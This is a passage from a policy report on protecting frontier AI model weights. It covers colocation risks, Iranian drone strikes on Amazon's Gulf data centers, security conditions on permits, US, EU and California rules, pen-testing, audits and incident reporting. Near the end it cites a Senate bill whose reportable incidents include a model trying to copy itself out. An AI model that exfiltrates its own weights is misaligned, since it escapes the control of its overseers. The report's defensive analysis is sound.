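### Buildings shared with other tenants

A company that rents data center space abroad may be in a colocation facility, where several tenants lease racks and share power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, a Lawfare article, that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. American and Chinese companies are both expanding in Southeast Asia, where space is scarce, and landlords rarely say who their other tenants are.

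Shah, a former Commerce Department official, and Feldman worry more about people than about hacking. Short-term contractors replace servers all the time. A technician or tenant with regular access could plant a listening device near a rival's rack, or swap a part for one that secretly sends out data. Flaws in shared software and cooling systems also sometimes let one tenant see or disrupt another's work. They say tampering is possible anywhere but much easier overseas, where oversight is weaker.

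They describe no known theft of a model this way. Their scenario, in which an American company trains its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant, is also unlikely at the frontier, where a single training run occupies a very large cluster. Copies used for inference are a more realistic target. A developer can lower the risk by renting a whole building, or at least a locked hall, and bringing its own technicians. Where it can't do either, it can run only older models.

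In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman say that this rule is effectively dead, and that the Trump administration shelved a later measure against Chinese equipment in American data centers to avoid antagonizing Beijing. Companies therefore have to find out for themselves who their neighbors are.

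### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

In March 2026, in the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Kelvin Chan (2026) reports in *Iran’s revenge*, for the Associated Press, that the strikes damaged structures, cut power, and led to water damage from putting out the fires. The sites' guards, fences, cameras and alarms keep out intruders but can't stop drones.

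Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). An Iranian news agency said Iran chose the Bahrain site because it supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, though nobody has said publicly whether the strikes affected that work. A data center that serves both banks and an army can become a military target, which puts all its customers at risk. It is also easy to disable, since losing some of its outdoor cooling units may be enough to shut it down.

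More than six months after the damage, Amazon had restored only five services at each location, and over 130 in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The article also reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Emirates' planned five-gigawatt campus. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April, and that Amazon has stopped trying to recover data there that customers had not already moved.

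A strike doesn't give the attacker the weights, and a developer with another copy loses only chips and time. Those losses can still exceed the savings from building in the Gulf. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more. A 5 percent annual chance of losing a whole gigawatt site would cost an average of $2.5 billion a year, which would cancel the Gulf's $3.5 billion advantage in less than two years. The 5 percent figure is only an assumption, and no strike has destroyed an entire AI campus. Builders seem to think the risk is lower, since work on more than $100 billion of Gulf projects has mostly continued.

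The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, says Emirati officials are revising their plan for the five-gigawatt campus, which will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and, for the most sensitive data, underground halls or sites inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned.

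Spreading computing across many sites makes models harder to protect from theft. Ten small sites are harder to destroy than one large one, but running a model at all ten means guarding ten sets of doors, technicians and cables. Training across them would also need heavy traffic between sites, which the draft SL5 standard restricts. Dispersal therefore suits public inference and ordinary computing. An unreleased model is better trained at a single well-defended site far from any likely war, with a backup of the weights under equal guard elsewhere.

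### Government land and national laboratories

A government can also offer its own land and set security terms for the companies that build there. The most heavily guarded candidate sites in the United States are the national laboratories, some of which design and maintain nuclear weapons. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, examines what happens when AI companies move into the labs. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer, and Congress has given the Energy Department $150 million to build AI models with industry.

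The laboratories have decades of scientific data and can produce more with physical simulations that few others can run. Companies that partner with them could use that data to train better models, and the government could test the models on problems such as faults in aging warheads or intrusions into its networks.

The classified weapons systems are on closed networks, which CSIS warns are not immune to attack, but much of the surrounding research runs on less restricted computers and cloud services. An intruder looking for commercial secrets there might also learn something about nuclear work. Even if he didn't, the government might mistake the intrusion for spying on its nuclear forces and retaliate far more strongly than it would over a stolen product.

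CSIS sees some benefit in this, since fear of retaliation could deter thieves. Relying on that fear seems risky, because a state that wants a model badly may misjudge the response, and a commercial theft could then turn into a nuclear crisis. CSIS also expects attackers to go around the laboratories and target partners with weaker security, as the Chinese hacking group Silk Typhoon has done with stolen access keys and cloud accounts. A new AI site on laboratory land should therefore have its own network, staff and accounts, and share guards and fences with the weapons work but no computers.

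### Countries without a frontier company

Most governments have no frontier developer to protect, so their concern is whether they can keep using models that belong to others. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

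Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in England, conclude that almost no country can train models at the leaders' pace. The cost of the best models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China already have most of the computing power. Countries can still control inference, data and how people use a model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep openly published models as a fallback, and share capacity with neighbors.

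What such a country needs to protect depends on whose model it runs. If it hosts a foreign company's closed model, it has to guard weights it doesn't control. In return, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, it can inspect and tax the site and require the company to work with local partners, though the model will fall behind without the company's updates. Encrypting the weights lets the developer trust a foreign data center with them, but it also makes the country more dependent, because the developer can withhold the key. A local data center holding encrypted weights might therefore have been no help in June.

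An openly published model avoids that problem, because the country has its own copy and nobody needs to steal the weights. The country still has to protect its officials' questions and the private data it adds in further training, and to prevent tampering with the model. An isolated inference site modeled on RAND's could do all three, even if built to a lower standard than SL5. It would not remove a weakness that the developer had deliberately put in the model, and many of the best open models come from China. A government that used one for sensitive work would need to test it thoroughly and keep it away from systems where a single hidden instruction could do serious harm.

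## Attach security to public support and check that it works

A government can make land, permits, power and tax relief for data centers depend on how well the builder protects its models. It can also set security terms for what it buys, write rules for everyone, make companies pay for the harm a theft causes, or do part of the security work itself. The United States, the European Union and California have tried some of these tools since January 2025. Most of the resulting measures are voluntary or cover only what a government buys, and hardly any specify a security level.

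### The tools and their limits

Governments can attach security conditions to public support with little new law, because an agency can write them into a lease or a grant. Builders that dislike the terms can decline the support, which limits the damage from a badly chosen condition but lets the least careful builders opt out. A government also has to weigh security against its other goals for the deal, such as low electricity prices for nearby residents.

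Purchasing rules put similar terms into contracts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* welcomes such rules in the latest US defense act. These rules have less influence on a developer that earns most of its revenue from businesses and consumers, because it can turn down government contracts.

Binding standards cover every developer, so complying puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. This would remove Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause. But officials may require the wrong level of security, and rules are slow to change when attackers improve. The American Security Project would start by naming AI data centers the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector, because no federal agency is now responsible for setting minimum security for them.

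Warnings alone do little when the risky choice is cheaper. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, recalls that the House intelligence committee warned in 2012 about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

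Liability would make a developer pay for the harm its stolen model does to others. In the earlier example, charging the developer for the $30 billion that falls on the rest of the country would raise its best security budget from $1.08 billion to $2.66 billion without any official choosing a standard. But nobody can sue over a theft that stays secret. If only a quarter of thefts were discovered, the developer would expect to pay a quarter of those damages and would spend about $1.59 billion on security. It would also have a strong reason to hide a breach. Lawmakers could weaken that reason by capping damages for companies that report promptly, though a court would still struggle to value a few months of lost lead.

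Public research money helps every developer without slowing any of them down. IAPS wants DARPA to hire two program managers, one for the security of AI hardware and one for physical supply chains, and also suggests small-business grants and prizes. Nevo's proposed sprint toward SL5 is a much larger version of this idea. But nobody is required to use the results of publicly funded research.

A government can also share what its intelligence agencies learn about attackers and help companies check their staff. According to American Security Project, no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers unless the sites host federal systems. Sharing threat information also faces legal obstacles. A 2015 law protected companies that passed threat data to the government, but it lapsed in September 2025 and Congress extended it only through September 30, 2026. Intelligence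 agencies will also hold some information back to protect their sources, so a company can't count on a warning.

Finally, a government can own the secure sites, which would let it control the guards, staff and design without bargaining with a builder. The administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. At $50 billion or more per gigawatt, that would buy less than one gigawatt. The request is part of a $350 billion package that needs a separate budget bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the defense budget's future uncertain now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress.

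Some in Congress have considered going further. An amendment to a House bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would have officials study a single, highly secure government project to develop artificial general intelligence, and prepare ways to protect the weights of advanced models. But public ownership would not guarantee security, because foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, according to IAPS. A government site also would not protect copies of a model that its developer keeps elsewhere.

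### An example with faster permits

Suppose a company plans a one-gigawatt site for training frontier models, and building it abroad would be worth $1 billion more than building an ordinary site at home. This figure assumes that the risk of attack has removed most of the gain from building in the Emirates, which was estimated at about $3.5 billion before the war with Iran. The government offers permits that would open the home site six months sooner, worth about $2.7 billion by the earlier estimate of the cost of delay. In return, the site must reach a stated security level.

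The company accepts the security condition if meeting it costs less than $1.7 billion, the difference between the $2.7 billion and the $1 billion it would gain abroad.

| Condition for the faster permit | Assumed extra cost | Net value of accepting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2, which the company already meets | None | $2.7 billion | The site opens sooner with the same protection |
| Full SL3 | $0.3 billion | $2.4 billion | The company builds at home with somewhat better protection |
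| SL4, in a building with room for an SL5 enclave | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | The company builds at home, but only just |
| SL5 on opening day | $5 billion | A loss of $2.3 billion | The company builds abroad |

With the lowest condition, the public grants a six-month speedup and gets no new protection. With the highest, the model ends up under another government's jurisdiction, perhaps with weaker protection than at an ordinary home site. The costs are guesses, except for $900 million of the SL4 figure, which is the earlier estimate for designing a building that developers could later convert to SL5. A government would need real bids to set the level.

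The result also depends on the size of the offer. If the permits saved only three months, they would be worth $1.35 billion, and the company would accept conditions costing at most $350 million. Requiring SL4 would then lead it to build abroad. Adding a 10% electricity discount to the original offer would save the company a little under $60 million a year, or about $600 million over ten years, and raise the most it would accept to about $2.3 billion.

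The United States has an advantage over most countries because American companies supply most of the world's AI chips. IAPS notes that governments could use a data center security standard in export rules as well as in purchasing. If chip licenses carried the same security terms everywhere, a company would save nothing on security by building abroad. It could still turn down the faster permit and build an ordinary site at home, so companies would decline the permit if its conditions were far too demanding.

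A faster permit is worth the most before construction, when nobody can test the finished site, and the government can't take back the time saved. Power discounts and tax relief come every year, so a sensible arrangement would tie the permit to the building's design and these yearly benefits to tests of how the site performs.

### The two American orders of 2025

President Biden's order of January 14, 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), tied the use of federal land to security. The Defense and Energy departments were each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. Applicants had to submit a security plan, including rules on who and what could enter, and the departments had to consider these plans when choosing among applicants.

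The order required the leases to include technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including the security of model weights. Operators also had to let the government's AI Safety Institute study the risks of their models, report their investors, and limit the role of anyone the two departments objected to on national security grounds. The Defense Department had a year to write rules protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. Those rules had to include the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the program that approves commercial cloud services for federal use. The order did not use RAND's scale, but FedRAMP covers unclassified systems, so its standards were well short of SL5.

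The lease had many terms besides security, including new clean power to match the site's use, plans for using American-made chips, and spare computing for small firms. The schedule was also awkward, because companies were to aim to start building by January 1, 2026, two weeks before the hardware rules were due.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before anyone could see how builders would respond. Its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), offers builders more. Projects that commit at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand can qualify for loans, grants, tax incentives, purchase agreements, federal land and quicker environmental reviews.

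The order contains no terms for protecting models. Protecting national security is only one of several ways a project can qualify. The order requires financial support to be consistent with national security and makes leases on military bases subject to "security and force protection considerations". An agency could use that wording to add protection for weights, but it is not obliged to. New America, a Washington think tank, argues that policymakers have neglected the security of AI data centers compared with their energy supply, and describes even the Biden order as heavily focused on energy.

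### Defense contracts and high-security sites

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in the same month as the second order, calls for technical standards for high-security data centers, which are meant to withstand SL5-level attackers. The plan is not law, however, and American Security Project found in June 2026 that the government had not yet produced the standards. NIST's draft recommendations are too basic to take their place.

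Congress has gone further for the Pentagon's own suppliers. The defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, has two relevant sections. One of them, Section 1512, gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for the AI systems it uses and until August 31, 2026 to report on threats, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists counterfeit parts, poisoned data and unauthorized access among the risks the policy must address.

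AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defense secretary to create a security framework for contractors that develop, store or host AI for the department. The framework covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods behind a model. Protection must match the damage a theft would do, and the strictest tier must be similar to the protection of national security systems, the government's term for its classified and most sensitive military networks. That tier is the closest any binding American measure comes to a high security level, though it is not one of RAND's security levels.

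The Pentagon then has to put these requirements into its purchasing rules. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that they would also become part of the department's existing program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. The government would therefore not need a new inspection system.

The section sets no deadline for the framework itself, only for a progress report to Congress 180 days after the act became law. It also covers only AI that the department acquires. A model that a developer keeps for its own research, as Anthropic intends to do with Model 2, could fall outside the rules even though a thief would want it most.

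The secretary also has to weigh the benefits of protection against how much it would slow AI down. That is the right comparison, but contractors can use it to argue against every requirement, and delays are much easier to document than prevented thefts.

### Voluntary standards and the White House accord

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up a voluntary system for the most capable models. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking skills. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

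The order calls for protection against hackers and disloyal insiders as a condition of the government's access to the model, but it sets no standard for the developer's own security. It also creates a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, which should help data center operators along with everyone else.

The detailed framework came in August, but the government kept it private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics fear officials may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. In September a coalition urged the president to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). There are good reasons to keep attack methods and test results secret, but when the rules are secret too, customers, investors and smaller developers can't tell whether the framework sets any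 security level.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

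The accord's most useful part for security is the outside auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Its controls mostly cover what a model might do, such as breaking into other systems or helping to make weapons, and include little on theft of the model itself. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centers run Anthropic's models, are not among the six. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

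Gan finds a similar limit in his model of the race between developers. If every developer raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of a catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent, because each would still gain as much from moving fast.

### Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

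The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. It is a voluntary way to show compliance with the act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter have to specify which attackers their security should stop. These must include at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. A draft had named RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final code doesn't mention RAND's scale, but the attackers it lists are roughly those of SL3.

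California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. The state doesn't set the level of security, so a company that commits to little is held only to that. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, about what a one-gigawatt site costs its owner every hour.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Security level |
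|---|---|---|
| January 2025 order on AI infrastructure | Through leases on federal land, until its revocation in July 2025 | FedRAMP's high-impact standards for hardware, and unnamed standards for weights |
| July 2025 order that replaced it | It has no terms for protecting models | None |
| AI Action Plan, high-security data centers | No | The most capable states, as at SL5 |
| Defense act for 2026, section 1513 | On contractors, once the Pentagon writes the rules | Top tier similar to national security systems |
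| June 2026 order and August framework | No | None in the order, and the framework is private |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes | "Adequate" |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the act | Non-state attackers and insiders, roughly SL3 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The company chooses |

Congress may add a national rule. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk management framework, but describes the scope and timing as uncertain because government is divided. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that a revised outline of one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective. If that minimum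 also let each company choose its own level of protection, it would mainly extend California's approach to the rest of the country.

### What existing standards miss

An official writing a security condition today would probably choose a standard that auditors already know. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used standards with the way companies train frontier models. These standards include NIST's catalogs of security controls, the international standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2, a common audit for companies that handle customers' data. None of them was written for AI training, though they work well for the systems they were written for and much of what they require is still necessary.

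The biggest mismatch between ordinary data center security and training clusters is in the network. Ordinary data centers put their defenses where traffic enters and leaves, and split the inside into zones with checkpoints between them. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips at very high speed, through equipment that has no points where a defender could inspect it. An auditor could find every required firewall in place and still learn almost nothing about whether an intruder could move from one chip to the next.

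The foundation finds that current standards also don't adequately cover who may read the most valuable files, called checkpoints, or how to tell whether someone has altered them. Developers regularly save the model's current state as a checkpoint during a long training run so that they can resume after a fault. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so a developer that keeps 50 of them has 50 copies to guard, often in storage that engineers set up for speed and convenience.

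The management network raises a similar problem, because an intruder there can spread across the whole cluster. The chips, network cards and switches also run their makers' built-in software. Few companies make this equipment, so buyers have little power to demand better security.

Detection is harder as well. Standard monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic, and stopping a cluster to investigate is expensive, since a one-gigawatt site costs about $23 million a day at the earlier estimate. A manager who sees an ambiguous warning will be tempted to keep training. The standards also rarely cover signals that leak from the hardware, except in classified buildings.

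Until a proper standard exists, the foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where they don't fit. Developers should treat checkpoint storage as one of their most privileged systems, isolate the management network, and rehearse their response to stolen weights or a sabotaged training run. The foundation studied only training sites with a single owner and a single user, and it expects to find many more problems when it considers inference and shared buildings.

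IAPS proposes writing the new standard in phases, starting with current best practice and later adding protection against leading states. Phasing also suits conditions on public support, because a government could start at a level builders can reach and announce the next one years ahead. A condition that requires only ISO 27001 or SOC 2 would resemble the first row of the permit example, because large operators commonly hold these certificates already.

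### Testing by attack

The most direct way to check a developer's security is to pay skilled people to attempt a theft. The developer could place a dummy file the size of a frontier model inside the protected area and give testers several months to try to get it out. The test would show how far they got and how long the defenders took to notice. Someone other than the developer should choose the testers, and most of the developer's staff should not know the dates.

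A test's budget should match the attacker's. Ten tests at the $10 million RAND assigns to a state's standard operation would cost $100 million, a little over 1 percent of what a one-gigawatt site costs each year. Nobody will pay for ten tests at the $1 billion budget for a top-priority operation, so for SL5 a government would have to test parts of the system separately and rely on design reviews for the rest.

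Even a good test record is limited evidence of security. If the testers are as skilled as the real attackers and all n of their attempts fail, a government can be 95 percent confident that the chance of an attempt succeeding is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 26 percent after ten failures and 9.5 percent after thirty, which is about the point at which the thief in the earlier deterrence example gave up. A single success by the testers reveals a real weakness at once, but one clean test a year provides very little assurance.

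Outside testers also need permission, or they end up in disputes like the one between Cathedral and Anthropic. A government could require developers to admit approved testers and protect those who stay within agreed limits from lawsuits.

### Audits

Audits cover what attack tests can't, such as whether the company checks new employees, removes access when people leave, and knows where all its weights are. They only work if the auditor has a definite standard to measure against. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises this kind of objection to OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which includes outside audits and a rule linking government purchases to compliance. The proposal lists duties, but the most important ones depend on earlier steps that it doesn't spell out.

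Who picks the auditor also matters, because a company that hires its own can drop one that is too strict. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft from June, would have government-licensed outside bodies audit frontier developers. Licensing lets the government remove a lax auditor. However, few people understand both AI clusters and state espionage, and many of them work for the developers. Auditors of the most sensitive sites would also need security clearances to learn what real attackers are doing.

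### Incident reports and the congressional letters

Most American AI companies have no duty to report attempted thefts, and the American Security Project finds the same gap for unauthorized access to data centers. Security firms have exposed such intrusions, but companies rarely tell the relevant agencies or the public.

On September 30, 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to their model weights, and for a description of their defenses. Khanna warned that Chinese theft of the weights could erase the American lead in one click. The companies did not immediately comment.

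These are the right questions, since failed attempts show what attackers want and how they work. But Khanna was in the minority and could not force anyone to answer. His party takes control of the House in January 2027, and its committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. A legal duty to answer would still be more useful, because it would produce answers every year in the same form, rather than the single set that a letter or subpoena produces.

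Under SB 53, the theft of weights must be reported only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft by a foreign intelligence service that hurt no one would not count. The European code is stronger and requires signatories to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. IAPS suggests creating a similar duty through the planned American rules on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, or through government contracts, and would include near misses.

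The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from June, has the best definition so far. It counts theft of the weights, credible evidence of an attempt, and any serious weakness that would make theft possible. It also covers a foreign adversary's use of insiders, tampering with suppliers or checkpoints, and a model that tries to copy itself out. The bill is not law and concerns only AI for the Pentagon, but other reporting rules could borrow its list.

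A reporting duty would also make a year without reported thefts better evidence that few occurred, since most thefts would come to light. The government would get this benefit even if the reports were confidential. Keeping reports confidential and publishing the number of incidents each year would give companies less reason to hide breaches. The penalty for concealing a breach should be much larger than any penalty for suffering one.

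### Signs that the rules are failing

The most likely failure is compliance on paper only, where complete documents satisfy the auditor but testers can still steal the dummy file. Warning signs include every site passing on the first attempt, and a company certifying its training cluster while running copies of the same model in a rented hall that the certificate doesn't cover. A company can also narrow a standard until it complies, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers.

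Unreported breaches are harder to detect, but there are signs of them. If journalists, customers or foreign governments keep discovering incidents before the company reports them, its reports are incomplete. A frontier developer that reports no attempted intrusions for a year is more likely to have failed to detect or report them than to have faced none. A sudden fall in reports soon after the first large fine would suggest that companies are hiding incidents.

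Builders' decisions also give some evidence of whether the security condition is set at the right level. If many builders take the faster permits and their spending on security doesn't change, the condition is too weak. If none apply and new sites keep opening abroad, it is probably too strict, although slow grid connections could have the same effect. When a site fails a test, the government can suspend the site's yearly power or tax relief and require the developer to move its newest model elsewhere until the site passes.
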